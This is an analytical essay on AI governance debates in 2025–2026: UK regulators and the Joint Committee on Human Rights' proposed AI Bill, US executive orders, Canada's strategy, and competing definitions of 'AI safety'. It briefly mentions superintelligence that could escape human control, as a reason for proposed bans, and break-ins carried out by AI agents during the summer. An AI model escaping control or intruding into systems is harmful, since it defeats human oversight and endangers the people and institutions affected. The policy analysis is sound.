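Discrimination is hard for an applicant to detect because she sees only her own rejection. In a tribunal, she must present facts that suggest discrimination before the employer has to explain itself, and the most useful facts, the pass rates, are in the retailer's files. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) proposes compulsory bias assessments for high-risk systems and a reversed burden of proof, so that victims of algorithmic discrimination could get redress more easily.

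Data protection law gives people extra safeguards when a machine alone makes an important decision about them. The retailer could argue that these safeguards do not apply because a manager chose whom to hire, even though he never saw the 800 people the tool had rejected.

### Whether existing regulators are enough

The equality and data regulators already have duties that cover much of what the critics want. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the Information Commissioner's Office told the committee that AI raised complex privacy problems, but that it did not consider them "insurmountable under the current legislation". In Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, even human rights advocates who call "AI safety" a distraction from unequal harms want governments to apply existing human rights standards and see no need to "reinvent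 the wheel". They add that companies must disclose enough for people to use those rights.

Lack of money is a large part of the problem. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported after a hearing in February 2026 that at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI and none is dedicated to it. Regulators warned at the hearing that legal powers alone would not be enough. In May 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that the government still lacked ways to measure whether AI oversight was effective (Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*).

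Regulators also lack the power to test AI systems before release or to stop a release, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), and the law applies mainly to whoever uses a system. In the example, most of the legal risk falls on the retailer, although the software firm chose the instruction and knows far more about the tool.

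### The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposals

To help answer this objection, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed in 2024 that the UK AI Safety Institute work with sector regulators to test products in real settings, perhaps starting with AI tools that the government was piloting. The safety institute's work would then cover the people and procedures around a system as well as frontier models.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also wanted Parliament to give the testers legal powers. According to press reports at the time, three of the four main developers had failed to give the UK testing institute the early access it had requested. Under the proposal, companies would have to hand over models, training data and documents, including estimates of energy use and information on labour practices. The testing institute and the regulators would be able to block the release of products that seemed too dangerous,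 such as voice-cloning systems that fraudsters were already using. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested that industry might pay through fees, as drug companies and banks do.

Blocking releases makes sense for a voice cloner, which has a fairly narrow use, but it would be a crude remedy for the retailer's tool. The model behind that tool might summarise reports or translate letters elsewhere without harming anyone, and it discriminated only because of the software firm's instruction. If context matters as much as the Ada Lovelace Institute says, regulators need power over hiring products more than over the models they are built on.

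### What the Joint Committee asked for

The Joint Committee on Human Rights made the most detailed proposal. Its members come from both Houses of Parliament and several parties. Over an inquiry that began in July 2025, they took more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. They heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and about systems that flag workers for discipline without good cause. On 14 September 2026 the committee concluded that the law lets powerful developers pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to prevent harm. It asked for an AI Bill with several main parts:

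- Bans on some uses, after a public consultation. Candidates include subliminal techniques, software that infers emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data.
- Approval in advance for systems that pose a high risk to human rights.
- Duties on developers, suppliers and users to check for unacceptable risks, with heavier duties where the danger is greater.
- A duty to tell people when AI with significant effects on them is in use, and to explain what it is for.
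- A single independent regulator that could test systems, withdraw them from the market, punish companies and order remedies without great cost to the victim.

Under the committee's proposals, the rejected applicant would know that a tool had screened her and could complain to one regulator. The software firm would have had to check what effect its instruction had. The committee also wanted the government to clarify that a "human in the loop" does not by itself count as meaningful human involvement, so the retailer could no longer rely on its manager's signature.

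The UK institute would keep its role as a tester of powerful models. Mondaq reports that the committee wanted to give the institute a basis in law and require developers to submit new models. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's full report also proposed prohibiting artificial general intelligence and superintelligence that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by escaping human control. A committee concerned with rights put loss of control and discrimination in one bill. Davies and Birtwistle argued in 2023 that protection from different harms "need not be a zero-sum game", because testing before release and clearer responsibility would help with many of them.

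Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), lawyers at the firm Brabners, doubted in *AI & Human Rights* that a single regulator could do all this. They warned that a central body might impose the same rules on every industry and lack the knowledge to judge AI in fields such as healthcare or legal services. The critics' own argument about context supports them in part, since sector regulators know their sectors best. A central body could still take complaints and fill gaps between regulators while leaving hospitals to the health regulator, but it would then depend on the same underfunded organisations.

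In November 2026 the Commons business committee also called for a new regulator separate from the UK institute. The committee's plan, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, would have the institute supply technical evidence, ministers decide what risks were acceptable, and the regulator enforce the limits. Neither committee followed the Ada Lovelace Institute's earlier suggestion that the testers themselves be able to block a release.

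The government's answer to the Joint Committee was due by 14 November. In early December the prime minister, Andy Burnham, committed to major new safeguards before the G20 summit he is to host in November 2027. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* linked his change of priorities to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and to the letter from the directors of the AI Security Institute.

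## The argument over safety, opportunity and the goals that neither covers

Burnham's promise of new safeguards departed from his party's initial policy. In January 2025, six months after winning an election, the Labour government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which treated AI mainly as a source of growth. Other governments were moving the same way. The summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 had dealt mainly with safety, but for the Paris summit of February 2025, French President Emmanuel Macron preferred an optimistic programme of innovation, investment, environmental sustainability and access for everyone, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025).

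Many politicians now describe AI policy as a trade-off between safety and opportunity. In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, Abeba Birhane calls this one of the most common ways of framing AI and one of the worst. Birhane runs the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin and spoke at the Paris summit. She thinks the framing leaves out who holds power over the technology. The best-known speaker at the summit instead thought that governments had put too much weight on safety.

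### Vance in Paris

JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He added that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", a line that The Spectator put at the top of *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

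Vance gave an economic reason and a political one. The economic reason was that restrictions protect dominant companies. A legal team costing €2 million a year hardly matters to a company with revenue of €100 billion, but it would take a fifth of the revenue of a start-up earning €10 million. Vance said that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had burdened small firms with endless legal costs, and that some had blocked European users to avoid them.

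His political reason was that rules made in the name of safety can become rules about speech. He cited the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content. He said that stopping a predator from reaching a child online is quite different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that a government considers misinformation.

The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift over AI. American business welcomed Vance's speech, which Michael Richards (2025), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, called a much-needed change after two summits about safety. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised Vance in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* for rejecting the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrict a possible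 danger before it is proven. Vance was a little more careful than some of his admirers, saying that his position did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", according to The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open Forward Looking AI Agenda* (2025).

The economic reason is sound in general, but Vance's examples do little to show that AI safety work harms innovation. The GDPR is a privacy law, and the Digital Services Act mainly concerns online content. Testing by the British and American institutes is voluntary, and the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to developers of the most advanced models, who are rarely small. He also credited America's open regulatory environment with attracting investment, and said the United States would probably receive over half of the roughly $700 billion the world would spend on AI in 2028. But America also has the largest technology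 companies and the deepest capital markets, so the forecast can't show how much of that share is due to light regulation.

### "Limitless opportunities"

The Trump administration has tried to combine opportunity with some attention to security. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), President Trump credited American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and also acknowledged that advanced AI raised new national security concerns. That month he set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

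In his next order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), signed on 29 September, Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". He said the new term better reflected the "limitless opportunities" of the technology. The text, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* printed in full, does not mention risk. According to the newspaper, Trump wanted to improve public opinion of AI. It cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

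The order changes little in law for now. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), another law firm's briefing, notes that the order carries no penalties and that "Super Intelligence" currently has the legal definition that "artificial intelligence" had. Trump nevertheless posted on 8 October that the White House regards anyone who uses the old term as "THE ENEMY". His science adviser had until late November to propose a new definition to Congress. If Congress adopted a narrower one, laws written for AI could cover fewer products.

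The choice of words also confuses the debate about risk, because federal agencies must now use a term almost identical to "superintelligence" even for an ordinary spam filter. As Tom's Hardware pointed out, scientists use "superintelligence" for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Senator Bernie Sanders has co-sponsored a bill to ban the development of such AI.

On the day of the order, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Christian Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance again preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

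### Does fear of superintelligence concentrate power?

A week before the order, Matthew Petti of Reason, an American libertarian magazine, attacked the safety movement on different grounds. He argued that fear of superintelligence makes AI less transparent and puts it in fewer hands, and he blamed the leaders of the AI industry as well as their critics.

Petti believes many researchers at the leading companies share an almost religious expectation that superintelligence will soon replace humanity. He cites Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and has publicly put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at 10 percent. Petti argues that people who expect this will want a trusted few to control the technology. He sees this thinking reflected in *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by well-known figures in AI safety. In the happier scenario, the American government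 brings all the AI companies under presidential control, and a benevolent AI eventually runs a world government. Petti thinks a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public unable to understand AI or build defences against its harmful uses.

The origin of people's fear does not show whether the danger is real. Petti also questions the assumptions behind that fear, including whether an AI system that improves itself would become uncontrollable and whether greater intelligence would be enough to overcome human resistance. His point about concentration applies well to bans and to licences that only a few companies could obtain, but badly to a rule requiring companies to publish their test results, because that would give the public more information.

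The cost of computing is also a simpler explanation for why so few companies lead the field. *Code Dependency* (Shearer and Davies, 2026) points out that the most advanced models depend on infrastructure that only the largest technology firms own. Even if a government repealed every safety rule, a newcomer would still need the chips and data centres.

### Trust as a condition of growth

People who want both safety and growth usually answer Vance by saying that customers won't adopt what they don't trust. Peter Kyle made this argument when he renamed the UK institute. DNA India's *Trump renames AI as 'Super Intelligence'* reported similar points from two of the executives at the White House in September. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to give customers confidence that the technology works as intended, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that America could "win safely".

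The argument is plausible for organisations that would bear the consequences of a failure. A bank that fears hackers could take over its customer service system will wait before installing it. Tom's Hardware also cites a poll in which 79 percent of Americans considered AI safety more important than having frontier models. But such polls are weak evidence of whether distrust is slowing adoption, because someone can want stricter rules and still use a chatbot every day.

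If safeguards matter because they create trust, a government has no reason to prefer an effective safeguard to an ineffective one that reassures people just as well.

### Canada's target

Ignacio Cofone, a professor of law at Oxford, thinks the Canadian government has made this mistake. He writes in Policy Options that the government, in its 2026 AI strategy, reasons that safety leads to trust and trust leads to adoption. It wants 60 percent of businesses to use AI by 2034 and projects $200 billion in growth. It also promises a fundamental right to privacy but sets a target only for adoption.

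Cofone asks whether each of the safeguards limits what a company may do. A "Trusted AI" certificate is voluntary and has no effect on products without it. Canada's AI Safety Institute will evaluate models and publish its findings, but it can't stop anyone from using the models. Under Bill C-36, which followed the strategy, a lender must tell a customer that an automated system decided on her loan, and she may ask what data it used, but the bill does not restrict what the system may decide about her.

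Even the new controls on "surveillance pricing", in which a seller works out how much each customer will pay, may fail to protect customers. A shop's software might learn from thousands of other customers that people who buy baby formula at night rarely compare prices. The shop could then charge a new parent more at 2 a.m. without knowing anything private about him. A rule about his personal information would not help him much, because the shop inferred his behaviour from other people's data. Cofone therefore wants the law to limit what companies can do with such inferences.

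He somewhat overstates how far anyone can hold the government to its target. No court will punish ministers if only 50 percent of businesses use AI in 2034. He also acknowledges that the strategy offers remedies to victims of deepfakes. But journalists and voters can check whether the government has met a numerical target by its deadline, so officials will feel more pressure to meet it than to fulfil a promise that nobody can measure.

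### Britain's plan and who gains from it

Shearer, of the think tank Common Wealth, and Matt Davies, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, wrote about Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan as it stood in early 2025. They say the plan has three aims: to build computing power, data and skills; to spread AI through business and public services; and to support "homegrown" AI companies. They welcome the government's readiness to intervene, but say it focuses more on changing where companies develop AI than on changing what kind of AI they develop or who benefits.

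A British champion could behave like OpenAI or Meta, or sell itself to one of their rivals, as DeepMind, the best-known British AI company, did to Google. A company's presence in Britain also does not guarantee that public services will benefit. Babylon Health promised the National Health Service large savings because patients would use its chatbot instead of seeing a doctor. According to Shearer and Davies, the company had oversold its technology and the savings never came.

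Shearer and Davies expect employers to use AI to break jobs into smaller tasks and to take decisions away from the people who do the work. They don't expect mass unemployment to come in one wave. A worker could keep her job but lose most of her say in how she does it, a loss that would not appear in employment or productivity figures. They want the government to strengthen workers' rights and involve trade unions before it pushes AI into more workplaces.

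They also want the public to get something in return for its support. A company that uses public computers or data might have to give the state a stake in the company, share its private datasets or publish its models. Public computing power would go first to small organisations, independent researchers and non-profits. Even the UK institute, which they admire, could end up giving the largest developers free testing and publicity.

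Some companies would probably refuse such terms and build elsewhere. Shearer and Davies accept this risk because they think Britain can follow the leaders cheaply and get a good deal of public value from existing models. That is a reasonable bet for clerical work and perhaps for many hospital tools, but a worse one if the most valuable uses of AI need the newest models, which foreign companies can withhold.

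### Work and democratic control

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, is more hostile to the industry. In a programme it wrote during the federal cuts of 2025, it complained that the best-known warnings about AI, whether about biased software or human extinction, were often remote from people's material lives. It proposed to organise workers, connect groups with different expertise, build campaigns around everyday grievances, impose a "zero-trust" policy on AI companies and support public innovation not centred on AI.

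For data centres, the institute would count permanent jobs separately from temporary construction work, which companies often fail to do when they promise jobs. It would also count the tax breaks companies demand and the effect of higher energy costs on local businesses, which companies tend to leave out. A town could easily ask for these figures before approving a data centre. The institute notes that local campaigns in the Netherlands and Chile led to pauses in construction. It also wants campaigners to take up the use of personal data to set individual prices and wages. Its claim that the industry has a basic incentive to hurt working people is too sweeping, since a company can profit from a tool that helps nurses, but its questions about a particular data centre do not depend on that claim.

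John Howard, an Australian policy analyst, is mainly concerned with democratic control. In *AI policy is stuck on productivity*, published in Pearls and Irritations, he says that most governments think about AI in terms of national competitiveness or growth, and that accountability to citizens remains marginal. He argues that if an AI system denies someone a benefit, that person must be able to understand the decision, contest an error and hold somebody responsible.

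Birhane looks beyond the countries that sell and buy most AI. She liked the Paris summit's attention to the public interest and the future of work, but said that it overlooked corporate power, state surveillance and military AI. She also doubts that more representative data will be enough. A technology company could collect excellent health data and keep nearly all the benefit. She wants governments and funders to support efforts such as African data workers' unions and Karya, an Indian organisation she cites as an example of workers owning intellectual property. Data workers label the examples from which AI models learn, often for foreign clients. Their earnings don't appear in safety tests of the finished model or in growth figures for the country that uses it. She also asks governments to publish how they buy AI, how much they spend and what assurance they have that a system is fit for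 purpose.

### One contract, scored twice

An invented contract shows how the longer list of goals can change a decision. A benefits agency receives 200,000 claims a year and employs 400 caseworkers at £40,000 a year each. A supplier offers a five-year contract for an AI system that would decide 140,000 of the claims without a caseworker. The agency could then cut 250 posts and save £10 million a year. The system would cost £4 million a year, leaving a net saving of £6 million a year.

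Caseworkers get 3 percent of these claims wrong, or 4,200 a year. The system gets 2 percent wrong, or 2,800, and professional hackers have failed to break into it. If safety and growth were the only goals, the minister should sign.

The new system would make decisions harder to contest. At present a claimant can ring a caseworker and ask for reasons, and the agency corrects half of its errors, which leaves 2,100 people a year with a wrong decision. The new system would make fewer errors, but it would give no reasons and few staff would remain to hear appeals, so the agency would correct only one error in ten. That would leave 2,520 people a year with a wrong decision.

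Dependence on the supplier undermines the saving. After five years the caseworkers have gone, and only the supplier's software can read the case files. Replacing the 250 caseworkers would cost £10 million a year, so the supplier could raise its price from £4 million to nearly £10 million before the agency had a reason to leave.

The minister could ask for different terms. The agency would keep 50 of the 250 caseworkers to hear appeals, which would cost £2 million a year and again correct half the errors. The supplier would have to give reasons for each decision, store the files in a format that competitors can read, and fix the renewal price now.

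| | Contract as offered | Contract with new terms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the system each year | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Wrong decisions left after appeals | 2,520 | 1,400 |
| Net saving each year, first five years | £6 million | £4 million |
| Highest likely price at renewal | nearly £10 million | £4 million |
| Posts lost | 250 | 200 |

The minister should now refuse the first contract and try to get the second. The supplier may charge extra for the new terms, but the agency has £4 million a year to bargain with.

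Two of the three additions matter even to someone who cares only about safety and growth. Appeals affect how many people suffer from errors, and dependence on one supplier affects how long the saving lasts. Jobs are different because the lost posts counted only as a saving in the growth score. One minister may accept the loss of 200 posts while another does not, and their disagreement can't be settled by arithmetic.

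### Can anyone be held to so many goals?

Failure is harder to establish when an official has ten goals instead of one, because the official can usually point to something that went well. Long lists also let ministers promise cheap services to taxpayers and secure jobs to unions without admitting that the two may conflict. This is a serious objection to the critics, particularly to AI Now, whose plan for campaigners would make poor instructions for a government department.

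But Canada's strategy shows that a government can escape accountability with a short list of goals too. By Cofone's account, the strategy makes two main promises, adoption and protection, and sets a number and a date only for adoption. Dropping the promise of protection would shorten the list without making it easier to hold ministers to account for harm. In his speech, Vance likewise promised a "pro-worker growth path" and said that AI would never replace human beings, but he gave no figure by which workers could judge the result.

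How a government combines its goals affects which bids it accepts. If the benefits agency added up points for each goal, a bid that saved a lot of money could win even with a useless appeals system. The agency could instead set minimum conditions, such as a rule that no contract may leave more people with wrong decisions than before, and then choose the cheapest bid that meets them all. An auditor could check each condition separately. Shearer and Davies propose something close to this when they attach conditions to the use of public computers and data.

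Minimum conditions work less well for "democratic control" or "corporate power", which have no obvious unit of measurement. Governments can still publish narrower facts, such as how many contracts went to the same supplier or how often an appeal succeeded, but this won't remove conflicts between goals. Each extra condition also makes a contract slower to agree and may discourage small suppliers, as Vance would expect, so a few conditions that somebody checks are more useful than a complete list.

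In October 2026 Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The reported subjects do not include jobs or market concentration.

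## How much the word "safety" should cover

Critics of the AI institutes often ask governments to look beyond safety, to fairness or rights. But if AI safety means preventing any harm from AI, discrimination is already a safety problem. Under that meaning, a government that founds a safety institute and neglects discrimination has divided the work badly, which is not a fault in the idea of safety. If AI safety means preventing catastrophes, the critics are asking for something outside it. Researchers disagree about which meaning is better, and even about which is older.

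### A definition that takes in every harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition of AI safety. They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI systems. Research on reducing bias, loss of privacy and environmental damage from AI therefore counts, as does research on preventing terrorism and loss of control.

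Many researchers would probably accept this definition if asked, yet act on a narrower one. Philosophers call the concept people think they are using the manifest concept, and the one that actually guides them the operative concept. The founding document of Britain's institute, for example, listed bias among the first subjects for testing, but the ministry later said bias had never been a priority.

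Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe two narrower concepts used in the field. The "catastrophic conception" limits AI safety to large-scale harms, mainly from future systems. Under the "engineering conception", a project counts only if it uses the techniques of safety engineering, such as listing hazards and estimating how likely each one is. That would exclude philosophical work on whether an intelligent machine would seek power, although such work has been central to the field.

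The two philosophers want a definition to explain what holds the field together and to help reduce harm. On the first point, they argue that much technical work has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. Someone who studies how to filter out one is likely to learn something about filtering out the other.

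On the second point, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they would prevent. The second does the same but automatically favors work on future catastrophes, and the third automatically favors engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first to prevent the most harm. If work on catastrophes does the most good, it will rank highest there without special preference. They suspect it won't, but offer no estimate.

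A funder would find this ranking hard to carry out. Suppose it can afford one of two projects. Audits of hiring tools would spare 2,000 people a wrongful rejection. Research on biological safeguards would have a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a pandemic that kills 10 million people, so it would save 100 lives on average. To compare the projects, the funder has to decide how many wrongful rejections are as bad as one death. It also has to trust a probability that nobody can check. If the true figure is one in 10 million, the research would save one life on average instead of 100.

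A funder in this position might do better to give each kind of harm its own budget and specialists. It could still call all the work AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore make a good case that bias research belongs to the field, but a weaker one for their practical proposals, such as not having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams at AI companies.

### What even the broad definition leaves out

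The broad definition leaves out some moral questions about AI. Even if an AI system decided every benefit claim in a country correctly, citizens could still ask who gave the system's owner so much authority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place such questions of power and legitimacy largely outside AI safety because they are not really about reducing harm. They say much the same of justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and of explanations that people deserve for their own sake. Work on the benefits of AI, such as new forms of political representation, is also outside AI safety.

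The broad definition therefore addresses some critics' concerns better than others. Michael Birtwistle's complaint about biased systems concerns harm, so he can accept the definition and blame the institutions. John Howard wants AI to be accountable to citizens, and Shearer and Davies want the public to share in what it produces. A government could prevent many harms without achieving either aim.

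### How the meaning spread

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Fearnley and Habli, who work on safety at the University of York, trace how the meaning of "safety" has grown rather than defend a definition. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to expand over time. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for children who repeatedly and deliberately picked on someone weaker. The word later spread to milder behaviour, such as a single unintended slight (Haslam calls this vertical creep), and to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work (horizontal creep).

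Fearnley and Habli measure creep from the definition of safety used in safety science, the discipline behind the international standards for electronic systems in cars and factories. Under this definition, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. People have to judge how much risk is acceptable, and the answer varies by industry and use. Harm to health includes severe psychological injury, such as trauma, as well as physical injuries such as broken bones and burns.

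AI safety has spread horizontally to systemic injustice, such as discrimination and damage to democracy, and to existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. It has spread vertically to everyday mental wellbeing, and some researchers now want safety assessments of chatbots to include their effect on users' moods. Fearnley and Habli think the technology drove much of this. Engineers who built control systems for nuclear plants had no reason to ask whether those systems made users lonely, because the systems did not hold intimate conversations with millions of people.

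Their treatment of existential risk is open to question, because extinction would kill everyone and death is clearly a harm to health. They reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency, which is a fair point about some scenarios. But a pandemic that an AI system helped to cause would easily fit the old definition. It would be new in its scale and in the lack of past cases from which to estimate its likelihood.

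Who looks like the newcomer also depends on where the history starts. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) gives nearly the opposite history, in which people who feared extinction were the first to call their cause "AI safety" and groups with smaller concerns then took over the name. The first group switched to "AI alignment", and outsiders took that name too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini partly support this history, since they think the catastrophic conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety". But if the history starts with safety science, extinction and bias are both late additions. Neither history shows which meaning people should use now.

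### What creep gains and costs

Horizontal creep encourages developers to consider how different harms interact. Fearnley and Habli also expect it to improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The method began in the British nuclear industry more than 60 years ago. If "safe" could mean safe from discrimination, burns or a pandemic, a developer has to say which harms it considered and for whom it reduced them. This benefit depends on somebody demanding a safety case, because otherwise a company can call its product safe without explaining what it means.

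The main problems with horizontal creep are overload and quarrels. Fearnley and Habli quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compared AI safety with the work of the American agency that protects workers from physical harm. He asked readers to imagine that the agency also had to prevent discrimination and retrain people who lost their jobs. His comparison is a good argument for dividing the work among several agencies, but it does not show that discrimination is less harmful than physical injury. American law deals with both.

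Vertical creep can bring attention to people whom the older standards missed. A chatbot that mildly upsets most users may seriously harm a lonely teenager. But vertical creep can also put severe and mild harms under one heading. If a company published a single safety score, the score might rise because its chatbot had become more polite, even if the chatbot had also become easier to trick into giving weapons advice.

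A broad definition of safety also makes it easier to make misleading claims, a practice that Fearnley and Habli, citing other researchers, call "safetywashing". If a test counts every factual error as a safety problem, a more capable model will score better because it makes fewer errors, and its developer can announce a safety improvement without having done any safety work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find a similar danger in a narrow definition. A company that defines safety as preventing a future catastrophe can talk about it constantly while opposing rules on the products it sells today. Publishing a list of the harms a company tested for, with a separate result for each, would make both practices harder.

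### Five projects under three definitions

The table applies the competing definitions to five invented projects. "Narrow" means preventing catastrophes such as engineered pandemics or loss of control. "Safety science" means preventing unacceptable risks to health, property or the environment. "Broad" means preventing any harm from AI, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose.

| Project | Narrow | Safety science | Broad |
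|---|---|---|---|
| An audit of a hiring tool for bias | No | No | Yes |
| An evaluation of whether a model helps users make a bioweapon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A study of chatbots and mental health | No | Only for severe injury, such as trauma | Yes |
| A theoretical paper on whether anyone can measure fairness | No | No | Usually not |
| A model that discovers new drugs | No | No | No |

The bioweapon evaluation counts in every column because the table sorts projects by the harm they address, although an engineer might classify it as security.

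The drug model may save more lives than the other four projects combined, but it isn't safety work under any of the three definitions, because they concern harm from AI and its purpose is to fight disease. If its developers also checked whether it could design poisons, that check would count as safety work under all three.

Surprisingly, the paper on fairness may fall outside safety research, even on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition. They point out that the field generally assumes that an outcome is harmful and measurable, and work that questions these assumptions often doesn't count. Yet the bias audit depends on the paper's subject because, as in the earlier lending example, an auditor has to choose a standard of fairness before she can report a result. An institute that accepted bias audits as safety work but rejected the theoretical work as outside its scope would leave its auditors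 to make that choice with little help.

### Allies with different fears

Activists face a related choice about whom to work with. A "big tent" movement would accept anyone who wants stricter AI policy, whether they worry about jobs, children or extinction. A "small tent" would include only people whose main fear is superintelligence.

The newsletter AI as Normal Technology is written by two people who expect AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution did. In an October 2026 essay, they accept a surprising amount of the safety movement's case. They agree that governments spend far too little on protection against catastrophes. Their main example is a 2019 report which warned, before Covid, that a pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At least 11 expert panels have made recommendations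 since the 2009 flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them. The two writers think cybersecurity is in an even worse state. They also worry about gradual damage, such as news sites losing readers as people turn from search engines to chatbots.

They think the movement's central fear, that AI threatens human existence, is sincere but wrong, and that warning about it is bad for AI safety. They also dislike treating AI-assisted bioweapons as an "AI safety" problem to solve through methods such as alignment (making a model pursue the goals people intend). They think AI amplifies dangers that society already faces. Their earlier AI Snake Oil essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, made resilience the overall approach to catastrophic risks.

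This objection is that the label "safety" leads people to look for every remedy inside the model. It is separate from the complaint that the word covers too many harms. Good hospitals and fast vaccine production help a country whether a pathogen came from a bat or from a terrorist who used a chatbot. But these measures take years to put in place, and a government that tests models may learn sooner how much time it has to prepare.

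The essay also discusses why the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and predictions of catastrophe drew far more coverage than the summer's real break-ins by AI agents. Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). The essay explains that extinction is visceral, while hacks are in the news every day and the break-ins did no known harm to ordinary people.

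However, a harm can attract attention without winning support. The Effective Altruism Forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial that the Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. The researchers had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Human extinction came last, with 14 points out of 100. The trial took place six months before Coxon resigned, so opinion may have changed since. Still, it suggests that a movement that wants people to march or write to politicians will need to talk about other harms as well.

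The AI safety movement has had some success without mass public support. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the strategy of persuading insiders with tangible results, including President Biden's 2023 executive order. But Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the movement's older advocates may have to give up some control over its message. They would probably lose some control over its demands too. A trade union and a biosecurity expert can both support a law that makes companies publish test results, but they'll disagree about what a testing institute with 100 staff should do first.

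The number of people who take part in decisions about AI is separate from the number of harms that "safety" covers. The blog post *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) criticises a plan for safety-minded companies to build dangerous AI before their rivals do and use the lead to make it safer. It argues that the AI scene around San Francisco has shifted from a "large-coalition" outlook to a "small-coalition" one. Even someone who fears only extinction can want all of humanity to have a say in what those companies build.

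### The charge of censorship

A broad definition of "safety" gives opponents more to attack. Palladium claims that people who worry about misinformation and algorithmic bias really want to censor chatbots so that they never say anything "politically inconvenient". That poorly describes an audit of a hiring tool, which restricts nobody's speech. It is more accurate for some work on misinformation, where a tester has to decide which statements are false. When both are called "safety", a critic of the misinformation work can easily use it to discredit the audit.

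A narrow remit may not protect an institute much from its critics. The first American institute worked only on the safety of advanced AI, and Howard Lutnick still complained of censorship when he renamed it.

Some campaigners think the fear of political attack is exaggerated. garrison (2026) argues in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* that when one party supports a popular cause, the party looks better and the cause doesn't look worse. One of his examples is Senator Bernie Sanders' opposition to Flock surveillance cameras, which many people on the right praised while saying they disliked him. This is a reasonable argument for accepting partisan allies on a popular demand, such as strict rules for AI companies. It is a much weaker argument for adding subjects that divide voters, and a public institute, unlike a campaign, has to keep working when the other party wins.

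### Values behind a narrow word

Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, disputes that a narrow meaning of "safety" is the technical, neutral option, as people who prefer it often claim. She writes that "safety" sounds unobjectionable after years in which faulty systems denied people benefits and mistranslated refugees' testimony. But in her view, the idea of safety behind the Bletchley summit was about a far-future threat to humanity's existence rather than such cases. She traces that preference to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live hundreds of years from now or later. People who don't share these values might rank the dangers quite differently.

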